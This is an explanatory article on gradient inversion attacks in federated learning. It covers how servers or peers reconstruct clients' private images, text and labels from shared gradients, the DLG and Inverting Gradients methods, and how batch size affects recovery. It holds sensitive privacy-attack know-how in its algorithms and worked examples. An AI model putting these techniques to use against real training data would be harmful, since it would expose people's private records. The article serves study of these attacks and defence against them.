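# Recovering training data and labels from shared gradients, and what batch size changes

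## What is shared in joint training, and what one example's gradient reveals

A gradient inversion attack reconstructs training data from the gradients computed while a machine-learning model is trained. Such attacks chiefly concern federated learning, in which many parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave federated learning its name. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A server sends them the current model, and each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model, then sends back only that change. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) cites a brain-tumour project in which no single site had enough data, and federated learning let the institutions train together without moving all their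 data to one place.

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered images almost pixel for pixel, and sentences almost word for word, from shared gradients, which most people had long considered safe. Their method, gradient matching, adjusts invented inputs until their gradient equals the shared one. The attack is easiest when the gradient comes from a single example. Clients usually average gradients over many examples, which makes the attack harder. How much harder depends on whether the attacker wants the inputs themselves, the number of examples with each label, or which label belongs to which input.

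### From examples to a shared update

A classifier contains a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For one training example, meaning an input such as an image together with its correct label, a loss function measures how wrong the classifier's prediction is. Backpropagation then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back towards the input. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. It has one number per parameter, or 1,663,370 numbers for one small digit-recognising network in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. Training multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

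With a batch of B examples, the client computes a gradient $g_j$ for each example and takes the mean:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} g_j$$

In the simplest protocol, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the client sends only this average. The server combines the averages from all participating clients, weighting each client by its number of examples, and takes one gradient step with the result. In the original formulation, the batch is all of the client's data, but papers on attacks more often assume a smaller batch drawn from it.

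In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes several gradient steps on its own copy of the model and returns the altered copy, and the server averages the copies. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in mini-batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it returns its copy. McMahan and colleagues wanted to reduce communication, and FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step method. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) point out in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* that the server can still subtract the returned parameters from those it sent and divide by η to get the sum of all the local gradients. However, it doesn't have the intermediate models at which the client computed the later gradients.

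McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted that if the input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They expected a dense network to be a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

### Who sees the gradients

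The server can observe gradients because clients send them to it. *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2021) adds two other possible observers, an eavesdropper on an insecure connection and an intruder who has partly compromised a client's device and can read the gradients but not the data. In some systems there is no server, and clients exchange updates directly. Zhu and colleagues observe that any participant in such a system can attack its neighbours. *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed that one client can reconstruct another's images even when there is a server.

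An eavesdropper may have only the gradient. A server also has the architecture and the parameters, which gradient matching requires, and it may have a public dataset that resembles the private one.

An attacker's willingness to interfere with training matters more than its position in the system. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines an honest-but-curious server as one that may store each client's update and analyse it separately for any length of time, but may not interfere with training, change the architecture to suit the attack, or send out parameters that do not represent the model actually learned. A malicious server ignores these limits and sends parameters chosen to make the returned gradients more revealing. Researchers disagree about how much a malicious server should be allowed to change. Some earlier attacks insert an extra layer into the model.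 *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows changes only to the parameters, on the grounds that the parties normally agree on the architecture beforehand and would notice a new layer. This still assumes that clients will run whatever parameters they receive.

Both kinds of server seem less able to recover data if clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many updates, or if clients clip gradients and add noise for differential privacy. The derivations below assume that clients do neither.

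### The input as a ratio of two gradients

For one type of layer, recovering a single input takes one division. In a fully connected layer every neuron receives the whole input vector x. Neuron i multiplies x by its weights $w_i$ and adds a bias $b_i$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Write $s_i$ for the sensitivity of the neuron, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$. It sums up everything that happens between this neuron and the loss, however many layers that involves. Raising a weight by a small amount raises $z_i$ by that amount times the matching entry of x, while raising the bias raises $z_i$ by exactly that amount. The chain rule therefore gives

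$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = s_i\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = s_i$$

The shared gradient contains both quantities. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels $s_i$ and recovers x exactly, provided $s_i$ is not zero. The attacker does not need to know the label, the loss function or the later layers.

This observation comes from Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*. They re-examined a collaborative training system that Shokri and Shmatikov had published in 2015, pointed out that it could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, and proposed encrypting the gradients. Geiping and colleagues later extended the result to a stack of fully connected layers, showing that one layer with a bias is enough to recover the network's input, as long as some sensitivity in each layer is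 non-zero.

For example, an image of three pixels, (0.2, 0.6, 1.0), enters a layer of two neurons, and backpropagation gives the neurons sensitivities of 0.5 and −0.2. The client then averages this image's gradient with that of a second image, (0.8, 0.4, 0.0), whose sensitivities are 0.3 and −0.6.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gradient, first image | (0.10, 0.30, 0.50) | (−0.04, −0.12, −0.20) |
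| Bias gradient, first image | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| **Ratio, first image alone** | (0.2, 0.6, 1.0) | (0.2, 0.6, 1.0) |
| Weight gradient, second image | (0.24, 0.12, 0.00) | (−0.48, −0.24, 0.00) |
| Bias gradient, second image | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average weight gradient | (0.17, 0.21, 0.25) | (−0.26, −0.18, −0.10) |
| Average bias gradient | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Ratio after averaging** | (0.425, 0.525, 0.625) | (0.65, 0.45, 0.25) |

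With one image, both neurons return it perfectly. With two, each neuron returns a blend. Neuron 1 gives five eighths of the first image and three eighths of the second; neuron 2 gives a quarter and three quarters. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write out the general rule. The ratio at neuron i is a weighted sum of all the inputs in the batch, and the weight on input j is its own sensitivity at that neuron divided by the total over the batch:

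$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_{i,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}s_{i,k}}$$

The attacker sees only the total, so the proportions of the blend stay hidden.

The weights add up to one, but they need not lie between zero and one. If the second image's sensitivity at neuron 1 had been −0.3, the weights would have been 2.5 and −1.5, and the first "pixel" would have come out at −0.7, which is not a valid brightness. At −0.5, the bias gradient would have been zero, making the division impossible. At exactly zero, the second image would have contributed nothing, and the division would have recovered the first image exactly, even from a batch of two. Such zeros are common because the usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero whenever $z_i$ is negative, and the example then contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. Exact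 recovery therefore remains possible with a larger batch, although any given neuron is less likely to respond to only one example.

A more serious limit, unrelated to batch size, is that the ratio recovers only the input to the fully connected layer. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutions and put their fully connected layers at the end, so the ratio yields processed features instead of pixels. Reconstructing the image from those features takes a further step, usually some form of optimisation, which can fail. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) judge that for an honest-but-curious server, optimisation-based image reconstruction "appears improbable" on modern, performance-tuned networks, even at a batch size of one. Their conclusion covers image classification and object detection but not malicious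 servers, and it does not affect the algebra above.

### The gradient at a logit

Labels leak by a different route, at the other end of the network. The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class c:

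$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

In the derivative with respect to $z_i$, the logarithm of the sum contributes $p_i$ for every class, and the term $-z_c$ contributes −1 for the true class only. The gradient at a logit is thus $p_c - 1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for every other class. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) derived this formula in *iDLG* to recover labels. Zhang and Chow (2024) write it in *GDBR* as p − y, where y is the label vector, with a 1 in the true class and 0 elsewhere.

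Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The gradient at the logits is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Only the true class has a negative entry, and the simplest label attacks rely on this sign rule. Clients do not send logit gradients directly, but each logit is the $z_i$ of a neuron in a fully connected layer, so its gradient is that neuron's sensitivity. If the last layer has biases, their gradient is $p - y$. If it has none, row $i$ of the weight gradient is $p_i - y_i$ times the features entering the layer.

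Averaging treats this quantity more gently than it treats the inputs. Wainakh and colleagues work out the mean over a batch in which class i occurs $n_i$ times:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} p_i^{(j)} - \frac{n_i}{B}$$

Here $p_i^{(j)}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class i on example j. The count $n_i$ appears as a separate term in the sum. To recover it, an attacker has to know B and estimate the average prediction.

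### Inputs, label counts and label assignment

With a single example, there is only one input and one label, so they must belong together. With a larger batch, an attacker may recover some of the following but not others: the inputs, such as a hospital's scans; the label counts, such as three of eight patients having a tumour; label presence, meaning only that some patient has one; and the label assignment, meaning which diagnosis belongs to which scan. Label counts alone can do harm when the batch comes from one person's device.

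The assignment of labels to inputs is easy to confuse with the order of examples in a batch. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so no attack can tell which example came first, and this does not reduce anyone's privacy. Zhu and colleagues mention the B! possible orderings only because they suspected that these slowed their optimisation. Exchanging the labels of two inputs, however, produces different training data.

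The averaged logit gradient stays the same when two examples in a batch swap labels. Suppose a two-class model predicts (0.7, 0.3) for image A and (0.4, 0.6) for image B. If A belongs to class 1 and B to class 2, the logit gradients are (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.4), with mean (0.05, −0.05). If the labels are swapped, the gradients become (0.7, −0.7) and (−0.6, 0.6), but the mean is the same. The predictions depend only on the images, so the labels affect the mean only through the number of examples in each class. Evidence about which label belongs to which image has to come from the weight gradients, where each example's p − y multiplies that example's own features. That evidence is mixed with information about the inputs, so an attacker who has the correct label counts may still be unable to match labels to images.

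### Measuring a reconstruction

The simplest measure of a recovered image's quality is the mean squared error (MSE), the average over pixels of the squared difference from the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher is better. For pixels between 0 and 1, PSNR equals −10 log₁₀(MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 is 20 decibels and every tenfold drop in MSE adds 10. Neuron 1's blend in the table has an MSE of about 0.066 against the first image, or 11.8 decibels, and scores 7.4 decibels against the second. Reconstructions from a batch can come out in any order, so the experimenter must first match them to the originals.

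PSNR treats pixels as independent, but people don't see pictures that way. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give the standard example of blurring, which changes the look of an image a great deal but the squared error very little. They collected 484,000 human judgements on distorted image patches and found that distances between a trained neural network's internal activations matched those judgements far better than older formulas did. Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), rescales the activations to fit the judgements, and a lower score is better. PSNR can also disagree with how images look when it is used to score attacks. Geiping and colleagues averaged 19.83 decibels when reconstructing small images from an untrained network and 13.95 from a trained one, yet the images from the trained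 network looked better. Papers therefore usually report several scores. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) still gives PSNR, along with LPIPS and SSIM, an older index of structural similarity.

*Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) uses two scores specific to label attacks. Class-level accuracy is the share of classes recovered correctly, which measures label presence. Instance-level accuracy is the share of individual labels recovered correctly, including repeats, which measures the counts. If a batch holds three cats and a dog and the attacker answers one cat and three dogs, class-level accuracy is 100% but instance-level accuracy is only 50%. Neither score measures the assignment of labels to examples.

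All of these measures require the original data, which the experimenter has but the attacker does not. An attacker who recovers a sharp photograph of a face can see that the attack has worked, but Diana and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovers a row of numbers from a table can't tell by looking, because a blend of two people's records can look just like a third person's.

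## Deep Leakage from Gradients: matching gradients to recover a batch

Dividing one gradient by another rarely recovers pixels, because most image networks begin with convolutions. Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), by Zhu and colleagues, instead searches for an input and label whose gradient matches the shared one. It uses no prior knowledge of what the private data look like.

### The algorithm

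The attacker has the model, its parameters W and the shared gradient g. For a single example the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a dummy input x′ from random noise, in the same shape as a real input, along with K random numbers. Softmax turns those numbers into a soft label y′, a set of probabilities over the classes. A hard label could only jump from one class to another, whereas a soft label can shift a little at a time.
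2. Run the model on x′, compute the loss against y′ and backpropagate, as in ordinary training. This gives the dummy gradient g′.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two gradients, with one term for each parameter m:

$$D = \lVert g' - g\rVert^2 = \sum_m (g'_m - g_m)^2$$

4. Keep W fixed, change x′ and y′ in the direction that lowers D, and go back to step 2.

The attack can be worked by hand on a model that predicts wx + b, with half the squared error as its loss. Let w = 1 and b = 0, and let the private example be x = 2 with target y = 1. The error is 1, so the shared gradient is (2, 1). The attacker starts with x′ = 1 and y′ = 1, which give an error of zero and a gradient of (0, 0), so D, the squared distance between the two gradients, is 5. The derivative of D is −6 with respect to x′ and 6 with respect to y′. Subtracting a tenth of each derivative gives x′ = 1.6 and y′ = 0.4,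 and D drops to 0.046. The gradients now almost match, but the input is still a fifth too small, and the label has moved from the correct value of 1 to 0.4. A second step at the same rate moves x′ only to 1.605.

Plain gradient descent can therefore become very slow once the gradients nearly match. Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of D from its recent steps and can take longer steps where D is nearly flat.

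### Why the network had to be smooth

Lowering D requires its derivative with respect to the dummy input:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'} = 2\sum_m (g'_m - g_m)\,\frac{\partial g'_m}{\partial x'}$$

Each $g'_m$ is a derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter. The method differentiates it again with respect to x′, so the network must be twice differentiable.

ReLU causes trouble here because its slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. When a tiny change in the dummy image pushes a neuron's input across zero, that neuron's part of the gradient switches on or off, and D jumps. L-BFGS worsens the problem because, as Geiping and colleagues point out, its curvature estimate amounts to approximating a third derivative. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose derivatives are all continuous.

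They also removed the strides, which make a convolution skip positions and so shrink its output. They gave differentiability as the reason for both changes, but this explains only the switch to the sigmoid, because a convolution with strides is a linear function of its input and therefore already differentiable. Removing the strides more likely helps by keeping the feature maps large, which enlarges the fully connected layer that receives them and adds entries to the gradient.

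### Single images and sentences

Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers) and LFW (faces). They ran the optimiser for 1,200 iterations. Digits on a plain background were the easiest to recover, and faces took longer. The final images were nearly identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. The mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that used a generative network to synthesise similar-looking images.

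For text, Zhu and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. Words are discrete, so an optimiser cannot change them gradually. BERT converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, and DLG adjusted dummy embeddings instead. The attacker then replaced each one with the nearest entry in the model's embedding table. They allowed 100 iterations and showed results for three passages from a conference website. After 20 iterations, one passage contained the phrase "child care will be glare"; after 30, "glare" had become "available" and the passage was essentially complete.

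All these experiments used randomly initialised weights. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training, but they did not test it on a trained model. There is also some doubt about which networks the attack worked on. Zhu and colleagues reported using ResNet-56, a deep network, for the image experiments, but Geiping and colleagues, who built on the released code, attributed the tangible results to a four-layer convolutional network with a large fully connected layer.

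Zhao and colleagues reported that, even with one image, DLG had trouble converging and often recovered the wrong label. For one face image, supplying the correct label in advance cut the iterations needed to reach similar image quality from 200 to 90.

### Batches of up to eight images

With a batch, the attacker creates B dummy inputs and B soft labels, averages their gradients and compares the result with the shared average. Zhu and colleagues found that updating all the dummies together converged too slowly to be useful. They therefore updated one example per iteration, taking the examples in turn and holding the others fixed, and then saw fast and stable convergence. They reported these iteration counts for CIFAR images on ResNet-20, to which the table adds two rows of arithmetic:

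| Batch size B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations needed | 270 | 602 | 1,173 | 2,711 |
| Iterations divided by B | 270 | 301 | 293 | 339 |
| Possible orderings, B! | 1 | 2 | 24 | 40,320 |

A batch of eight needed ten times as many iterations as a single image, mostly because each iteration updated only one of the eight dummy images. Giving each dummy the 270 updates that a single image needed would take 2,160 iterations. The number of updates per image rose by only about a quarter. Zhu and colleagues gave no iteration counts for updating all the dummies together, so the size of the improvement from updating one at a time is unknown.

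The recovered batches had more stray pixels than single images did. Zhu and colleagues reported that DLG worked only up to a batch size of 8 and a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. They suggested adding noise, pruning small gradients and using larger batches as defences. Larger batches help, they wrote, because there are "more variables to solve". Each extra image adds unknown pixels while the gradient stays the same length.

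### Testing the ordering explanation

Zhu and colleagues had a different explanation for the slow convergence: they thought the B! possible orderings of a batch made it hard for the optimiser to choose a direction. But order does not affect the average, so every ordering of the true batch brings D to zero and is a correct solution that gives the attacker the data.

Suppose a batch consists of the numbers 1 and 3, and the client shares their mean, 2, and the mean of their squares, 5. Only the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) match both values, and either one reveals the batch. If the client shared only the mean, incorrect pairs such as (0, 4) and (2, 2) would also match.

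Orderings can still slow the search. If both dummy numbers start at the same value, every joint update changes them equally, and descent on the squared distance leaves both near 2.2. If they start slightly apart, they separate, but slowly. This gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' suspicion, but two dummy images drawn from random noise are practically never identical, or even close.

The iteration counts also don't grow in proportion to the number of orderings, which increases 40,320-fold while the iterations increase tenfold. Updating one example at a time gives the optimiser a smaller problem at each step, which would help whatever the cause of the slowdown, but it doesn't remove any orderings.

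Geiping and colleagues removed the ambiguity over image order in experiments with their own gradient-matching attack. They gave the attack the correct labels and put only images with different labels in the same mini-batch. Each dummy image then had a fixed label, so swapping two images would change the gradient and only one ordering could match. When the client made five passes over its data, the average PSNR still fell from 25.05 decibels for one image to 16.58 for a batch of eight. PSNR measures image quality, not speed, but the ambiguity can't explain this drop.

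Later papers attribute the difficulty to averaging gradients across the batch. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIA*, argue that the average hides how much each image contributed, and that an optimiser can reach a set of implausible images whose average gradient still matches the shared one. They therefore compare random subsets of the dummy images, as well as the whole set, with the shared gradient. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that such false matches can be exact, because for some fully connected networks infinitely many different batches give the same gradient. The proof requires a first hidden layer with fewer neurons than the batch has examples, and it does not guarantee that any of the alternative batches contain valid images.

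Similarity between the examples also matters. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that reconstruction got worse as more images in a batch shared a label. They also measured the cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the whole batch's gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It rose from −0.03 when no other image had the same label to 0.95 when four images shared it. When gradients are almost parallel, an optimiser has little information with which to separate the images. The ordering problem may also contribute, since images with the same label can trade places even when the attacker has the labels.

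Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size. The proof assumes that the function the attacker minimises is strongly convex, which implies a single lowest point. A batch containing two different images with the same label breaks this assumption, because swapping the images gives another point that is just as low. The bound is therefore weak evidence about how real attacks scale, although reconstruction quality did fall with batch size in their experiments, which used batches of up to 64 images.

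### Inverting Gradients: direction instead of distance

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues set out to attack the deeper ReLU networks used in practice, including trained ones. They still matched gradients but changed the distance measure and the optimiser.

They reasoned that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, and shrinks as training proceeds, while its direction carries information about the example itself. Their attack therefore ignores length and minimises

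$$1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets its weight. Natural images are mostly smooth, so penalising total variation is a simple image prior that steers the search away from speckled noise. The attack also keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range.

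Geiping and colleagues replaced L-BFGS with Adam, an optimiser common in ordinary training that needs only first derivatives. They gave it only the sign of each derivative, which shows whether to brighten or darken a pixel but not how strongly D responds. They allowed up to 24,000 iterations, each requiring roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. Unlike DLG, their attack does not search for labels; they assumed that the attacker already had them.

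They compared the two approaches on 100 single images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The older method got as many as 16 random starts per image and theirs only one. The average PSNR, in decibels, was:

| Network | Euclidean distance with L-BFGS, as in DLG | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow sigmoid network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Shallow sigmoid network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
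| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older method was far better, and nearly perfect, on the kind of network that Zhu and colleagues had used when its weights were random. It failed once that same network was trained. This result contradicts the claim that DLG works at any stage of training.

Geiping and colleagues also reversed their changes one at a time, testing on ten images with a trained ResNet-18. The full attack reached 20.12 decibels. Switching back to L-BFGS lowered this to 5.13, and switching back to squared distance lowered it to 15.13. Removing total variation lowered it only to 19.96, well within the margin of error. The gain on single images therefore came almost entirely from the optimiser and the cosine distance.

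### A batch of 100

Geiping and colleagues then attacked the average gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images on a ResNet. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the original object, and the paper displays the five best. The damage was very uneven, although they had expected averaging to blur all the images about equally. Which images were recognisable depended partly on the random starting point. A large batch may therefore protect most of a client's images and still expose some, and the client can't tell in advance which.

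"Deep Leakage from Gradients" assumes that the server knows how many images are in the batch. It suggests that a server without this information could try each plausible number and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.

When clients use FedAvg, smaller local mini-batches can make the attack harder. With eight images and one pass over the data, the average PSNR was 16.49 decibels when the client processed all eight together and 14.66 when it used four mini-batches of two. The PSNR fell because the update still covered eight images but combined four steps taken at different parameter values.

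Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the attack relied on information that clients need not share. Many deep networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch. The released code gave the attacker these private means and variances. When Huang and colleagues made the attacker estimate them during the search instead, the reconstructions of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost detail, and the reconstruction of a single high-resolution photograph was unrecognisable. Withholding the labels also lowered the quality. The result for 100 images is therefore better read as showing what a well-informed attacker could do.

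Other tests confirm that reconstruction quality generally falls as batches grow, but their results conflict on whether deeper networks make recovery harder. *FEDLAD* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that quality fell for both DLG and Geiping and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 batches of up to 32. Geiping and colleagues had reported that deeper networks offered hardly any extra protection, but when Guo and colleagues re-ran the attack, a single image on ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 on the shallower ResNet-18.

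The better of the two attacks on a large batch depends on the data. At a batch size of 40, Zhou and colleagues measured 6.48 decibels for DLG and 16.82 for Geiping and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100. On handwritten characters, DLG reached 16.18 and Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 9.64. Zhou and colleagues' own subset method reached more than 19 on both datasets. Later attacks are much stronger than either early method. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) calculates the inputs directly instead of searching for them. With it, a server that only observes honest training recovers 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images.

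## Counting unknowns and equations

A simple count tests Zhu and colleagues' explanation that larger batches protect data because the attacker has more variables to solve for. Each private example has d input values and K label probabilities, so a batch has B(d + K) unknowns. A model with P parameters supplies P equations, because the dummy batch must match every entry of the shared gradient. Unknowns outnumber equations once

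$$B > \frac{P}{d+K}$$

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. ImageNet images are usually fed to a network at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, gives 0.27 million parameters for ResNet-20 and 0.85 million for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The PyTorch documentation lists 25,557,032 parameters for ResNet-50.

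| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns per example, d + K | 3,082 | 3,082 | 151,528 |
| Equations, P | 270,000 | 850,000 | 25,557,032 |
| Largest batch by this count | about 88 | about 276 | about 169 |

At DLG's limit of eight images per batch, ResNet-20 still gives about eleven equations per unknown, so the count alone doesn't explain why the attack fails on larger batches.

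When unknowns outnumber equations, infinitely many batches will generally fit the same gradient. Geiping and colleagues compare this case to recovering an image from incomplete data. Most of the batches that fit look nothing like photographs, so an attacker with an image prior can discard them. An attacker therefore needs as many equations as unknowns only if they know nothing else about the data, and having enough equations doesn't guarantee recovery for any attacker.

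### Why enough equations may not be enough

Linear equations usually have one solution when there are as many equations as unknowns, but nonlinear equations can have several, as x² = 4 does. The gradient equations are nonlinear, and Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, found a case where they have two solutions. Their example is a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and loss log(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming the image by some factor reduces μ by the same factor, and the whole gradient stays the same if μ/(1 + e^μ) does. This expression is about 0.189 at both μ = 0.5 and μ = 2.51, so an image with μ = 2.51 has exactly the same gradient as a copy about one fifth as bright. When Zhu and Blaschko started DLG close to such a "twin", it converged to the twin. The dim copy still reveals the picture,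 though any noise left by the optimiser is more visible in it.

Equations can also be so nearly alike that a tiny error greatly changes the answer. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution (1, 1), but changing 2.001 to 2.002 moves the solution to (0, 2). The condition number of a system measures how much it can magnify errors. In an ill-conditioned system, a dummy image can match the gradient almost perfectly and still be wrong.

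Some equations carry no information about the exact pixels. When a ReLU neuron's input is negative for every example in the batch, its part of the gradient is zero. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch, hides the other values in a similar way. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) trained two networks with the same numbers of parameters and unknowns on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. One used ReLU and the other used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. In the ReLU network, at most ten of the 512 neurons in the second layer were active. On batches of 32, Geiping and colleagues' attack had an LPIPS score of 0.634 against the ReLU network and 0.192 against the Leaky ReLU network, where lower means a better reconstruction. The choice of activation made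 much less difference on CIFAR-10.

### The redundancy in a fully connected layer

Even when every neuron is active, many of the equations are redundant. For a fully connected layer with n inputs and m neurons, we can calculate exactly how many.

Put the B input vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with n rows. Put their sensitivities, each divided by B, in a matrix S with m rows. The layer's weight gradient is then

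$$G = S X^{\top}$$

Every row of G is a mixture of the same B inputs, so G has at most B independent rows, which means that its rank is at most B. Assume that B is no larger than m or n and that the rank is exactly B. Then B of the rows contain n free numbers each, making Bn. Each of the other m − B rows is a combination of those, and B coefficients describe it fully. The number of independent equations is

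$$Bn + B(m-B) = B(m+n-B)$$

The unknowns are the Bn entries of X and the Bm entries of S, for a total of B(m + n). This is B² more than the number of equations.

The shortfall reflects a real ambiguity. For any invertible matrix Q with B rows and B columns,

$$S X^{\top} = (SQ)(Q^{-1}X^{\top})$$

so the mixed-up sensitivities SQ and mixed-up inputs Q⁻¹Xᵀ give the same gradient as the true ones. Q has B² entries. An attacker can easily split G into two factors of the right shape, and *SPEAR* (2024) proves that exactly one Q then turns those factors into the real sensitivities and inputs. The hard part is finding it.

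If the layer has biases, their gradient adds m more numbers, namely the sum of the columns of S. Since G already restricts that sum to a B-dimensional space, only B of the new numbers are independent. The shortfall drops to B² − B. For a layer with 100 neurons and 50 inputs, and a batch of four:

| | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the gradient | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Independent equations | 584 | 588 |
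| Unknowns | 600 | 600 |
| Shortfall | 16 | 12 |

This layer has too few independent equations, even though its gradient has more than eight entries per unknown. Widening the layer doesn't help, because each additional neuron adds four independent equations and four unknown sensitivities. With 1,000 neurons, the gradient has 50,000 entries, but only 4,184 are independent. There are 4,200 unknowns, so the shortfall is still 16.

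With a single example and a bias, the shortfall is zero, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly. Without a bias, the shortfall is one, because the attacker knows the input only up to a scale factor. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, studied a final layer without biases, trained with label smoothing, which spreads some of each label's probability over the wrong classes. In their example, every scale factor between −2.00 and −1.33 produced a valid label and exactly the same last-layer gradient. They resolved the ambiguity by assuming that all the wrong classes shared the leftover probability equally, and recovered at least 99% of smoothed labels on three image datasets.

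With two examples and a bias, the layer's gradient leaves two numbers undetermined. The earlier table of three-pixel images gave the blends (0.425, 0.525, 0.625) and (0.65, 0.45, 0.25). Both private images lie on the straight line through those two points, and the missing numbers are their positions on that line.

For larger batches, Bouros and Liavas prove that the blends lie in the flat space of at most B − 1 dimensions that passes through all the inputs. The blends usually determine that space, so the attacker can search for the inputs inside it. For 16 CIFAR images, this cuts the unknowns from 49,152 pixel values to 240 coordinates (B² − B). Without added noise, the attacker can usually also read the batch size from the rank of the gradient.

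On a fully connected Leaky ReLU network, cutting the number of unknowns helped with batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images but made little difference with batches of 256. At 64 images, the restricted search scored 0.216 on LPIPS (lower is better), compared with 0.481 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. At 256 images the two scored 0.595 and 0.599, although the whole network still had more than two parameters per unknown. A looser version, which penalised images outside the restricted space but still allowed them, scored 0.139 at 64 images, even though it has as many unknowns as the original attack.

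Adding unknowns can even improve the result. Bouros and Liavas set the attacks to reconstruct 32 images when the ReLU network had processed only 16. Geiping and colleagues' attack improved from 0.206 to 0.155, and the restricted search from 0.119 to 0.042. The restricted search tends to get stuck and return the same image twice, and the extra dummy images gave it more chances to find the missing ones. The scores count only the best 16 reconstructions, which somewhat favors the larger search, but the improvement is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of variables is the main obstacle.

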